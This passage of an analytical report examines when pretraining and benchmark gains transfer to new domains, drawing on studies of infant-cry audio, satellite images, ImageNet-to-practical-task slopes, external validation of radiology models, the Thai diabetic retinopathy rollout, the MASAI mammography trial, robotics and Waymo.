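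In 18 of the 30 comparisons (the abstract still gives 17), the classifier trained on another collection did significantly worse than one trained on the target collection, after a correction for the number of tests. The score was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights every category equally. For one pair of collections, training on the first and testing on the second scored 0.196 higher than the reverse.

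Wu compares against a model trained on the target itself, which is a harder standard than Wang and colleagues'. The 18 results show that recordings from elsewhere are a poor substitute for the target's own. Testing for negative transfer requires adding the outside recordings to the target's own and checking whether the score falls. Wu did this in a separate experiment with two pretrained models, wav2vec 2.0 and CLAP, and two of the collections, donateacry and CryClass.

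| Model and target | Target only | Best other collection only | Combined, original labels | Combined, matched labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, donateacry | 0.571 | 0.786 | 0.639 | 0.706 |
| wav2vec 2.0, CryClass | 0.736 | 0.590 | 0.761 | 0.800 |
| CLAP, donateacry | 0.508 | 0.749 | 0.435 | 0.806 |
| CLAP, CryClass | 0.829 | 0.597 | 0.840 | 0.911 |

On CryClass, replacing the target recordings with others lowered the score, while adding others raised it. After Wu matched the labels across collections, the added recordings helped in all four cases. Wu also calls matched training the best option in all four, but in the first, training on the other collection alone did better. The only result that counts as harm under Wang and colleagues' definition is CLAP's drop from 0.508 to 0.435 on donateacry, when Wu combined the collections under their original labels. Wu found 349 groups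 of identical recordings with different labels in different collections, and in 292 of them the labels differed on whether the baby was hungry.

The experiments provide little evidence on whether the models' original pretraining on speech and other sounds helped. On donateacry, the noisiest collection, a classifier using the handcrafted measurements scored 0.271. Of the four pretrained models, two scored lower (0.205 and 0.219), one scored about the same, and one scored higher (0.318). The datasets contain only 1,496 recordings in total after Wu removed duplicates, so modest differences may be noise.

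### Earth observation

Models of satellite and aerial images offer a more direct test. Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse or Relearn?*, trained each network from pretrained weights and from random ones, and otherwise treated both in the same way. They expressed the transfer gain as a share of the pretrained model's lead over guessing:

gain = (pretrained score − random-start score) / (pretrained score − chance score)

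For example, if a pretrained model scores 60, a model trained from a random start scores 45 and chance is 10, the gain is (60 − 45)/(60 − 10), or 30%.

Averaged over the models, pretraining clearly improved results on five benchmarks, covering marine pollution, land cover, deforestation and two kinds of crop mapping. The largest gain was on marine pollution, which has only 1,433 training images. Pretraining helped little on burn scars and floods, probably because networks can learn these tasks well from scratch. Turkoglu and colleagues then left those two tasks out of their main analysis, so its averages come from tasks chosen because pretraining helped.

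The study trained the pretrained and randomly initialized networks for the same number of steps. A network that starts from random weights may need several times as many steps to catch up, as He and colleagues showed for object detection. Some of the gain from pretraining may therefore be a saving in training time, and the study does not show how much of the gain would remain after longer training.

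Pretraining on satellite images was not always better than pretraining on photographs. When every model received only the red, green and blue channels, DINOv3, which was pretrained on photographs, beat the best Earth-observation model by 9.6 points on marine pollution and 7.0 on land cover, where the score is the average overlap between predicted and true areas, out of 100. However, DINOv3 was larger than most of the other models. With the satellite's other channels restored, three of the five Earth-observation models scored between 63.6 and 65.2 on marine pollution, above DINOv3's 60.2, though that lead may come from the extra channels rather than the pretraining.

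Comparisons across papers are much less reliable. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) audited 152 papers and found 252 cases where at least two papers gave a score for what appeared to be the same model, benchmark, measure and test procedure. The scores differed by 5 points or more in 47 of these cases, and by 10 or more in 18. In one of the widest gaps, the model CROMA scored 30.1 at mapping cashew plantations in one paper and 62.2 in another. The second paper attached a more elaborate output network, but neither paper gives enough detail to establish the cause of the gap.

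Most of the repeated scores agreed closely, with a median difference of 0.1 points. Some of that agreement may come from researchers copying numbers from earlier papers, which Corley and colleagues list as a common problem. Outsiders often can't check, because 39% of the papers didn't release model weights. A forecaster can put some trust in a 3-point gain measured within one careful study, but not in one calculated by comparing scores from two papers.

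### Why pretraining fails

Pretraining sometimes fails to help because it didn't teach the model the features that the target task requires. CROMA has separate networks for radar and optical images, so researchers can test each on the other's images. In Turkoglu and colleagues' tests, the radar network scored 40.7 on marine pollution in optical images, compared with 63.6 for the optical network. But the optical network matched the radar network at spotting deforestation in radar images, so pretraining on a different sensor doesn't always fail.

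Pretraining can also teach a model to ignore information that the target task needs. An image classifier learns to recognize a dog wherever it appears in the picture, but a detector has to locate the dog. He et al. suggest this invariance to position as a reason why ImageNet pretraining did not help detectors place boxes precisely. On a stricter measure that requires close overlap between the predicted and true boxes, the detectors trained from scratch beat the pretrained ones by 0.8 to 1.0 points.

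Methods that make source and target features look alike can create false invariances. Suppose the source contains lorries and vans, and the target contains only vans. To make the two sets of features indistinguishable, the method has to move the lorries' features onto those of some target vans, and the classifier then labels those vans as lorries. Wang and colleagues derive this result formally. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of object detection, describes a related failure in which strong alignment blurs the difference between objects and background.

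Source and target labels can conflict even when the inputs match, as with the infant cries. Wang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the source has the same kinds of input as the target but random labels. There is nothing to learn from such a source, and using it will almost certainly make results worse.

Finally, fine-tuning can damage good pretrained features. Wu fine-tuned all of wav2vec 2.0 on the labelled CryClass recordings three times, and the runs scored 0.70, 0.27 and 0.38. A simple classifier on the frozen model scored 0.736. When Wu froze the model's first layers and trained the rest more gently, the average score rose to 0.822. Someone who saw only the first three runs might have blamed the pretraining for the low scores.

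### Telling harm from a lack of gain

To tell whether pretraining saved time or did harm, a researcher can train the same network on the same target data with and without it, tuning the settings for each and continuing until neither improves. If the pretrained model leads early and the other catches up, pretraining saved time. If the pretrained model is still behind at the end by more than the variation between repeated runs, pretraining did harm. In *Transfusion*, pretraining lowered a standard network's AUC for consolidation, a sign of pneumonia, from 85.5 to 84.4, but the variation between runs was about as large, so the result is not good evidence of harm.

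Fang and colleagues' check for room to improve is also useful when the two models perform equally well. If a strong specialist model does much better, the pretrained features probably lacked something useful for the target. If no model does better, the target may be easy enough to learn from its own data.

### How common is real harm?

The studies' counts can't be added together, because they answer different questions.

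| Study | What it compared | Result | Fits Wang and colleagues' definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mensink and colleagues | An extra source task, against ImageNet pretraining alone | 41% of 382 pairs lost more than 2%, with all labels | Yes, for the extra source |
| *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* | ImageNet weights, against random weights | Loss of 1.0 point with strong augmentation | Yes |
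| Turkoglu and colleagues | Pretrained weights, against random weights | Average gain on all seven benchmarks | Yes |
| Wu | Another collection, against the target's own | 18 of 30 combinations significantly worse | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Frozen DINOv3, against other models | Ahead on some tasks, far behind on others | No |

Among the comparisons that fit the definition, broad pretraining rarely did worse than starting from random weights, and the measured drops in performance were small. Besides the COCO result, the clearest case is the drop in classification performance in Harsy and colleagues' convolutional model. Harm was much more common when researchers added a second, narrower source to a model already pretrained on ImageNet. Mensink and colleagues' 41% figure probably overstates the risk for a developer who chooses sources carefully, because their study included unlikely pairs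 of source and target, and sources much broader than the target did little harm.

No study has sampled sources and targets in a way that would show how often pretraining does harm in general, and nearly all of the strict comparisons use images. The evidence so far suggests that when a broadly pretrained model performs disappointingly in a new visual domain, pretraining has more often helped too little than made results worse.

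## Do gains on a general image benchmark carry over to specialised tasks?

Pretraining usually helps on new kinds of images, but forecasting whether next year's better model will help more than this year's requires the transfer slope. Most of the evidence uses ImageNet as the source benchmark because it was the main one in computer vision for years. Early results suggested that progress on ImageNet carried over almost everywhere, but the link was much weaker in later tests on images that specialists had collected for their own purposes.

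### Twelve datasets from the web

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* tested 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, all retrained with the same settings, on 12 classification datasets covering food, pets, flowers, cars, textures, scenes and other subjects. The correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average score on the 12 datasets was 0.99 when the networks were frozen and 0.96 when they were fine-tuned, where 1 means that all points lie on a rising straight line.

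The researchers calculated these correlations on the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of images a network classifies correctly. On this scale, equal steps multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Going from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, and so does going from 98% to 99%. This makes easy and hard datasets comparable, but a steep line can represent a very small gain in accuracy on an easy dataset.

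Training the same 16 designs from scratch on each target lowered the correlation to 0.55. It was 0.86 on the larger datasets but only 0.29 on the seven with fewer than 10,000 images, too low to distinguish from chance. Better network designs apparently need many target images to perform better, unless pretraining supplies the features.

In the versions of these networks that developers had already released, ImageNet accuracy and transfer scores were only weakly correlated when the networks were frozen, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Four training choices explained this, among them label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less certain answers. Together they changed ImageNet accuracy by less than 1%, but they shifted the average transfer score by about as much as the gap between the best and worst networks. A developer can therefore gain a little on ImageNet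 in a way that makes the features much less useful for other tasks. Fine-tuning recovered most of the lost performance.

### Six practical tasks

Fang and colleagues found that all 12 datasets came from the web, often through Flickr or an image search engine, as did ImageNet. They therefore tested 19 networks, released between 2012 and 2022, on six datasets that specialists had assembled for a purpose. They pretrained none of the networks on target data but tuned each one on every task, trying many combinations of training settings and keeping the best.

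Across all 19 networks, a higher ImageNet score generally went with a higher score on the target task. The pattern was weaker when Fang and colleagues fitted a line to only the 14 networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet. The table gives their correlations and slopes for those 14, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The 95% ranges were calculated from the scores they list for each network, using the standard formula for a fitted line. The last column gives their slopes after adding two stronger networks.

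| Target | Measure | Correlation | Slope | 95% range of slope | Slope with two more networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | Accuracy | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.29 to 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Retinal photographs, blindness risk | Weighted kappa | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.07 to 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Proteins in microscope images | Macro-F1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.38 to 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Skin lesions, melanoma | AUC | 0.44 | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.13 | 0.08 |
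| Cassava leaves, disease | Accuracy | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Satellite images, land use | Accuracy | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.03 | 0.02 |

Weighted kappa measures agreement with the doctors' grades and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

For blindness, melanoma, cassava and satellite images, ten more points on ImageNet would bring at most 1.5 points on the target, even at the top of the range. For camera traps and proteins, 14 networks are too few to show much. The slope could be anywhere from zero to a half or more, and adding just two networks raised the camera-trap slope from 0.11 to 0.28. The common claim that ImageNet progress doesn't carry over to practical tasks is therefore well supported for four of the six tasks and unproven for the other two.

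A small slope also matters more where scores are already high. The 14 networks average an AUC of about 95.5 on melanoma. At a slope of 0.05, a gain of ten points on ImageNet would add half a point, closing about a ninth of the remaining gap. The advantage of the better ImageNet networks was clearer when Fang and colleagues scored melanoma by accuracy instead of AUC. They prefer AUC because fewer than one lesion in ten is malignant, so a network can score high accuracy while missing most cancers.

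To find out why the two studies differed, Fang and colleagues ran their training procedure on CIFAR-10, one of the original 12 datasets, which sorts small web pictures into ten categories. The strong correlation reappeared, so their procedure is an unlikely cause. The number of categories is also an unlikely cause, since CIFAR-10's ten fall within the range of the practical tasks, which have between two and 28. Dataset sizes were similar in the two studies. Fang and colleagues conjecture that a large enough model trained on enough web images will do well on any target dataset drawn from the web, because the target falls within what the model has learned, whereas nothing guarantees this for images from a microscope or a retinal camera.

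They support the conjecture by using a neural network's features to measure how far each dataset's images lie from ImageNet's. The practical datasets lie 152 to 231 units away and the web datasets 40 to 183, so the groups overlap. Photographs of aircraft, a web dataset, lie further from ImageNet than the camera-trap, cassava-leaf or satellite images. The protein images lie furthest of all and have the steepest slope. Distance from ImageNet therefore helps to distinguish the two studies but doesn't predict the order of the six slopes.

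Scores on the other practical tasks were a better guide than ImageNet accuracy. Fang and colleagues ranked all 19 networks on each task and compared that ranking with the networks' rankings by ImageNet accuracy and by average score on the remaining five tasks. For blindness, the rank correlation was 0.30 with ImageNet and 0.70 with the other tasks. For camera traps, the figures were 0.58 and 0.93. The two correlations were nearly equal for proteins and melanoma. The ImageNet correlation was slightly higher for the satellite images, where most networks score about 99% and much of the difference between them may be noise. Some networks are evidently better at practical images in general, in a way that ImageNet accuracy does not measure.

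### Was there room to improve?

Fang and colleagues used competition results to check whether a performance ceiling explained the flat slopes. Four of the six datasets come from Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions and publishes their leaderboards.

On the blindness task, the winning entry scored 0.936, and a single network from that entry scored 0.927. Fang and colleagues submitted their own networks to the same leaderboard, using larger images, extra training data and more varied augmentation. Their ResNet-50, a 2015 network, scored 0.896, and the larger ResNet-152 scored 0.890. Better scores were therefore possible, but the network with the higher ImageNet accuracy did no better. More augmentation alone raised the score by about 3 points out of 100, while the slope in the table implies that a ten-point gain on ImageNet would raise it by 0.1 points.

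The cassava competition gives independent evidence. Its winner reported 89.5% for EfficientNet B4, 89.4% for MobileNet, a small network for phones, and 88.8% for a vision transformer. A combination of networks reached 91.3%. Competitors on the protein task also beat Fang and colleagues' scores, using outside data and cleaner labels. On the camera-trap images, which did not come from Kaggle, Fang and colleagues reached 83.4% with a model pretrained on other data, compared with 78.5% for the best of the 19. A performance ceiling looks like a good explanation for the flat line only on the satellite images.

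### Better designs or more data

Fang and colleagues mostly varied the network architecture while the pretraining data stayed close to ImageNet, so their slopes show the effect of better architectures. Much of the later progress in vision came from larger and more varied training data, and any forecast computed from these slopes will leave out those gains.

They did test some models of this newer kind. OpenAI trained CLIP on images from the web paired with their captions, and the largest CLIP model in the test beat all 19 networks on all six tasks. On camera traps it scored 83.2% without the additional augmentation. It also took larger images as input than most of its rivals, so the data don't deserve all the credit. A fairer comparison holds the design fixed:

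| Design and pretraining | ImageNet | Camera traps | Blindness | Proteins | Melanoma | Cassava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 74.0 | 92.2 | 67.2 | 95.2 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 73.3 | 74.5 | 91.4 | 70.5 | 93.5 | 87.9 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 78.7 | 72.1 | 92.6 | 58.5 | 96.0 | 86.6 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 80.2 | 77.8 | 92.1 | 63.7 | 96.2 | 87.8 |

With CLIP's data, the ResNet-50 gained 3 points on the protein task and the transformer gained 5. The transformer also gained nearly 6 points on camera traps. Neither design improved on blindness detection. The ResNet-50 improved on proteins even though it scored almost 3 points lower on ImageNet, which is a reason not to read too much into ImageNet scores.

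### Ecology images and a corrected error rate

Most of the networks in these studies are now old. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 more recent models on nine ecology tasks, including naming plants from pressed specimens, recognising individual beluga whales, identifying fungi, and labelling animal behaviour in drone video. It scored every model with linear probes, which can understate how well the models would do after fine-tuning.

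ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variance in the models' average scores on the nine tasks. Spearman's correlation between the models' rankings by ImageNet accuracy and by average score was 0.55, and it was 0.42 among models above 75% on ImageNet.

Stevens converts these correlations into the chance that, of two models, the one with the higher ImageNet score is worse at ecology. He gives 22% for all models and 30% for those above 75%. Both figures are too low, because the formula he uses, ½(1 − ρ), belongs to a different statistic, Kendall's tau. Tau counts pairs directly:

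τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

If 70 pairs out of 100 agree and 30 disagree, tau is 0.4, and ½(1 − 0.4) gives back the 30%. Spearman's correlation is usually larger than tau for the same data, so putting it into the formula makes the rankings look more consistent than they are. If the two sets of scores roughly follow a joint bell curve, the conversion is

r = 2 sin(πρ/6), share of pairs misordered = ½ − arcsin(r)/π

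with angles in radians. For ρ = 0.55, r is 0.568 and the share is 31%. For ρ = 0.42, r is 0.436 and the share is 36%. Tossing a coin would misorder 50%, so among strong models ImageNet accuracy is a real but rather poor guide to which one an ecologist should pick. The figure of 36% is also uncertain. Stevens gives a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.65 for the correlation behind it, which corresponds to anything from 27% to 45% of pairs.

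Some of the disagreement comes from including specialist models for biological images. BioCLIP 2, for example, scored 80.0% on ImageNet and averaged 41.7 on ecology. DINOv2, a general model, needed 86.7% on ImageNet to reach the same average. The best models from five general families, all above 83% on ImageNet, kept their order:

| Model | ImageNet | Average on nine ecology tasks |
|---|---|---|
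| CLIP | 83.9 | 36.7 |
| AIMv2 | 86.7 | 36.9 |
| DINOv2 | 86.7 | 41.7 |
| SigLIP | 87.8 | 42.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 88.9 | 43.5 |

These are only five points, each the best model from its family, so they can't overturn a result from 46 models. They do suggest that ImageNet accuracy is more informative for comparing general models with each other than for comparisons that include specialist models. The average also includes plankton, a task on which every model that Stevens lists scored between 2.1 and 4.2 out of 100, so the ranking on that task is probably mostly noise.

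### Range restriction

Fang et al. and Stevens both found a weaker relation among the best models and took this as a sign that ImageNet had lost predictive power at the frontier. But excluding weak models lowers the correlation even if the underlying relation stays the same, an effect called range restriction. For example, height predicts basketball skill quite well among all adults, but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

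For a straight-line relation, the correlation r depends on three quantities:

r² = b²V / (b²V + E)

Here b is the slope, V is the variance of the models' ImageNet scores, and E is the variance of the target scores around the line. Removing the weak models reduces V but doesn't change b or E, so r falls. The narrower range of ImageNet scores also makes estimates of b less precise.

In Fang and colleagues' published scores for 19 networks, the slope of camera-trap scores against ImageNet scores is 0.39 and the correlation is 0.79. Keeping only the 14 networks above 70% on ImageNet cuts the variance of the ImageNet scores from 66 to 15. That narrower range alone would have lowered the correlation to about 0.5. It fell to 0.17, so the narrower range accounts for a little under half of the fall. The rest reflects a flatter fitted line, with a slope of 0.11. However, the 95% range for that slope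 runs up to 0.51 and includes the original 0.39, so the data are compatible with an unchanged relation.

The objection is weaker for blindness, melanoma and cassava, where the slopes are small and fairly precise. Over all 19 networks, the slopes are 0.09, 0.15 and 0.15, each at or just above the top of the range for the 14 better networks, which suggests that the lines did flatten. Early networks such as AlexNet were worse at every task, and the first improvements on ImageNet helped with all of them, but later improvements helped much less on these three.

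Range restriction can't explain the Google researchers' high correlations either, because their networks covered a narrower range than Fang and colleagues' 14 better networks, 9 points against 12. The Google researchers averaged over 12 datasets, which smooths out noise and raises a correlation, so the contrast is somewhat exaggerated. But the CIFAR-10 check, which used a single dataset, shows that averaging doesn't fully explain the contrast.

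The fall in correlation that Stevens reports, from 0.55 to 0.42, is much weaker evidence that the relationship changed. The intervals around the two correlations overlap almost entirely, and range restriction alone would produce some drop. Elsewhere the paper gives the fall as 0.82 to 0.55 and does not explain the discrepancy. Stevens reports no slopes, which could show whether the relationship changed. Range restriction does not affect his result for all 46 models, because it uses the full sample, which ranges from 34% to 89% on ImageNet.

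### A dataset built to be unlike ImageNet

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion by asking a narrower question, whether researchers would have judged the same network designs to be improvements if they had always used a different dataset. They built ImageNot to match ImageNet's size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, and to differ in most other ways. Its categories exclude all of ImageNet's. A language model picked the images by their captions, with no human checking, so many labels are wrong. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time.

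They then trained nine well-known designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet to recent transformers, with the same tuning budget for each so that they couldn't nudge the ranking towards the one they already knew. The nine finished in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies were much lower, at about 40% to 60% on ImageNot against 57% to 85% on ImageNet. But when the researchers divided each design's accuracy by AlexNet's, the two sets of ratios fell on a line with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99. In percentage points the slope is nearer 0.7, since a rise of 28 points on ImageNet went with a rise of about 20 on ImageNot.

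This is good evidence that the designs didn't succeed because of quirks of ImageNet. It is weaker evidence about specialised tasks, because the images still come from the web, there are a million of them, and the gap between AlexNet and the best network is wide enough to make a high correlation likely. The practical datasets have between about 3,000 and 46,000 training images, which fits the Google researchers' finding that better designs trained from scratch helped on larger datasets but not reliably on small ones.

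Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that ImageNet supports conclusions about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how accurate they will be elsewhere. The main studies they cite for stable rankings used web images, so their argument is strongest for such images. Forecasters also need to know the size of the gains, since ImageNet could rank models perfectly for retinal photographs even if each new model beat the last by only 0.1 points.

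### Ordinary objects in unfamiliar conditions

The practical tasks require models to learn new categories. Two other studies tested models on familiar objects under changed conditions, without adaptation. In that setting, accuracy on shifted data usually tracks accuracy on familiar data more closely.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, took 37,558 photographs of ten kinds of everyday object, such as cups, laptops and backpacks, in a blacked-out room. They used two levels of light and hundreds of combinations of shutter speed, aperture and sensor sensitivity. Of the 23 classifiers they tested, only two did about as well as they had on ImageNet, and the others lost between 10 and 50 points. Every model that scored above 80% had at least 200 million parameters and was trained on at least 400 million images.

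This is the best sign in these studies that scale brings gains beyond the benchmark. But it is only a pattern among released models, and model size and data size rose together, so the study can't separate their effects. Design seemed to matter less. When trained on ImageNet alone, a vision transformer and VGG-16, a network from 2014, performed similarly. CLIP's training also produced similar results in two very different designs when the amount of data was comparable. Much of the drop in scores came from badly exposed pictures, since on well-exposed ones eight of the ten best models matched or beat their ImageNet scores. Old data hurt as well. Most of ImageNet's pictures predate 2009, and only CLIP-type models not fine-tuned on ImageNet could recognise a modern phone.

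Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models on photographs that households around the world had taken of their own belongings. On DollarStreet, a collection from 54 countries, accuracy rose by 0.53 points for each point gained on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy explained 93% of the variance in DollarStreet accuracy, so a forecaster who looked only at the correlation would have expected much larger gains on DollarStreet than the models achieved.

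The paper calls this a large gap in progress because the slope averaged 1.44 on three standard robustness tests, which include sketches and artistic renderings of objects. That comparison is harsh, because early models did very badly on sketches and a slope above 1 partly reflects catching up. Compared with a slope of 1, which means that performance on the target improves as fast as on ImageNet, DollarStreet lags by about half.

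The gains also differed by region, which the average doesn't show. On DollarStreet, accuracy rose almost twice as fast on European photographs as on African ones, and the gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest. Some widening is expected, because a model with low accuracy everywhere can't have a large gap, but the best CLIP model still had a gap of 17 points. On GeoDE, a similar collection from six regions, the regions improved at more similar rates and the same model's gap was 6.5 points, so the widening may depend on how the photographs were gathered. In early experiments, Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a model on more representative images, which cut the regional gap by more than two thirds on both datasets. For household objects, at least, a modest amount of more representative data did more to narrow the gap than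 years of progress on ImageNet.

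## How do benchmark results compare with results in actual use?

The practical datasets in the last section were closer to real work than ImageNet, but they were still test sets, with images, labels and scoring chosen in advance. A deployed system has to handle whatever inputs it receives, and its results can differ from its test results for four reasons.

The data in actual use may differ from the benchmark's, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. The task may differ too. A benchmark may test only whether a system can spot a fracture on an X-ray, while a radiologist also compares the image with earlier ones, looks for other problems and writes a report. Results also depend on staff, who decide when to use the system and whether to act on its output, and on equipment, which can fail. Finally, a benchmark counts correct answers, but users may measure success differently, such as by cancers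 caught early in a screening programme or work finished at a software company.

A screening programme can miss many cases even when its model performs as well as it did in testing. Suppose a model catches 90% of the cases of an eye disease, both in a test and in clinics. If clinics can't use 20% of their photographs, and 10% of the patients whom the model flags never reach a doctor, then only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of the patients with the disease reach a doctor through the programme.

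### Radiology models at other hospitals

External validation means testing a medical model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. It nearly isolates the effect of different data, because the task and the scoring method stay the same.

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies covering 86 algorithms. About 81% of the algorithms performed worse on external data. Roughly half lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 24% lost at least 0.10. A second review, *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022), found 77 studies that allowed a comparison of internal and external performance. Performance on external data was 6% lower on average, with changes ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss, and 78% of the studies reported a drop of 10% or less.

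Radiology models usually perform slightly worse at a new hospital, and sometimes much worse. The true drop may be larger than reported, because fewer than a third of the studies in the second review used any outside data, and developers who expected a poor result had little reason to test on such data.

The average loss can also hide which kind of error increases. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) covers six recent models that all did somewhat worse on outside data. The largest drops were often in specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears. The specificity of one fracture model trained on younger patients fell sharply when researchers applied it to older ones.

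A model's specificity can fall sharply while its AUC barely changes, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, while specificity also depends on the threshold for flagging them. Suppose a model flags every scan that scores above 0.5, and a new scanner adds 0.2 to every score. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but many healthy patients now score above 0.5. The hospital could fix this by resetting the threshold using data from some of its own patients, without retraining the model.

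Models also transfer better with some kinds of medical data than with others. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists internal and external test results for models that diagnose Parkinson's disease. One brain-scan model had an accuracy of 96.4% internally and 98.2% at an outside hospital. A voice model's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups of speakers, and a model of movement and handwriting fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on a language left out of its training. This fits the coverage rule from the image studies, because a new language changes speech and handwriting more than a new hospital changes brain scans. A few of the listed scores are doubtful, though. One EEG model reached 99.9% on outside data, but the labels normally come from doctors' diagnoses, which are less reliable than that.

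### Eye screening in Thai clinics

External validation still uses stored images, so it doesn't test how a system works in a clinic. By 2018 Google had a model that detected diabetic retinopathy about as accurately as specialists. The company tried it in clinics in Thailand, where the national screening programme had too few specialists to read the photographs promptly. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020).

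In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%, as too poor to grade. Its designers had set a high standard for image quality to avoid mistakes, but nurses often worked in rooms they couldn't darken. The study's rules required a referral to a specialist whenever the system rejected a photograph, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in it. Slow internet connections delayed uploads, and during one two-hour outage a clinic screened only about half of the 200 patients it had expected. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part, because a referral could mean a long trip to a hospital.

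The model itself graded photographs accurately. *Real-time Diabetic Retinopathy Screening by Deep Learning in a Multisite National Screening Programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. It was right about sight-threatening disease 94.7% of the time, against 93.5% for retina specialists reading the same images, and it caught 91.4% of the cases of the disease, against their 84.8%. The accuracy carried over from the laboratory, and the difficulties came from lighting, connections, rules and travel. A forecaster who saw only the accuracy figures would have expected a smoother launch, while the field study alone might have led them to conclude that the model didn't work.

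### A randomised trial of mammography

A randomised trial can measure the model and the workflow together. Since 2021, the Swedish MASAI trial has compared two ways of reading mammograms, X-rays of the breast, in more than 105,900 women. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each examination. In the other, a commercial AI system scored each examination for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, two read those that scored 10, and the system marked suspicious areas for them. At least one radiologist still read every examination, although some AI researchers had expected radiologists to become redundant.

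In the trial's earlier results, from 2025, screening found 338 cancers in the arm with AI and 262 in the standard arm, while the reading workload fell by 44% and the rate of false alarms barely changed. Finding more cancers isn't clearly a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The more informative measure is the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include those the radiologists missed.

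Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported that measure in *The Lancet*. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI arm and 93 in the standard arm, or 1.55 and 1.76 per thousand women. The trial's definition of sensitivity combines the two counts:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI this is 338/(338 + 82), or 80.5%. Without it, it is 262/(262 + 93), or 73.8%. Specificity was 98.5% in both arms.

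The trial met its goal of showing that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces them. It also tested only one AI system, on one type of mammography machine in one part of Sweden, and has no results yet on deaths. But it is strong evidence that an image model can do well in ordinary clinical work, because the researchers compared whole workflows and used an outcome that matters to patients.

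### Robots trained in simulation

In robotics, controllers are often tested in a simulator. Engineers build a virtual robot, train its controller by trial and error, rewarding the movements they want, and then copy the controller to a physical machine. The sim-to-real gap is the drop in performance from the simulator to the physical machine.

Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, compares walking with hammering. The robot maker Figure gathered years' worth of simulated walking in a few hours, and its physical robot then walked without further adjustment. Hammering is much harder to transfer from simulation to a physical robot because a hammer shifts in the hand, while a floor stays still when a robot steps on it. If the simulator gets the forces and friction between hand and hammer slightly wrong, the robot may learn a grip that works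 only in simulation. Transfer is harder still for tasks involving ropes, balloons or half-full glasses.

This gap is mostly what this report calls a distribution shift. But unlike an image classifier's answers, a robot's actions change what it encounters next, so small errors can add up. Lee points out that the gap is very small for board games, where the rules are the whole environment, and also small for programming and for mathematics that a computer can check. He uses this contrast to argue that other white-collar work will be automated more slowly. Even without accepting his conclusion, a forecaster can ask how fully a benchmark reproduces the ways the environment responds to the system's actions.

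### Driverless cars

Few AI systems have as long a public record in use as Waymo's driverless taxis. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. According to that analysis, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

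On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says that nobody was hurt and no cars collided, paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. It continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, according to the car-news site Carscoops, it had issued two safety recalls, one without a fix.

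The two findings are compatible. A crash rate averages over ordinary miles, and a car that drives into an empty closure without hitting anything does not raise it. The regulator used a different measure of success, which includes obeying the police. Closures are also rare and vary widely, so even a very large number of miles may include few closures that resemble the next one.

Much less is public about how the system performs when it enters a new city, which is the closest thing here to transfer. Waymo first maps the streets and drives them with a trained person behind the wheel. It removes the driver only when it judges the system ready, so the driverless crash record leaves out the system's performance on arrival. In November 2025, when it announced driverless operation in five more cities, the company said it was finding fewer local peculiarities with each new one, but it gave no error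 rates. The 82% figure pools all the cities, and the older ones probably supply most of the miles, so a poor first few months in a new city would hardly change it.

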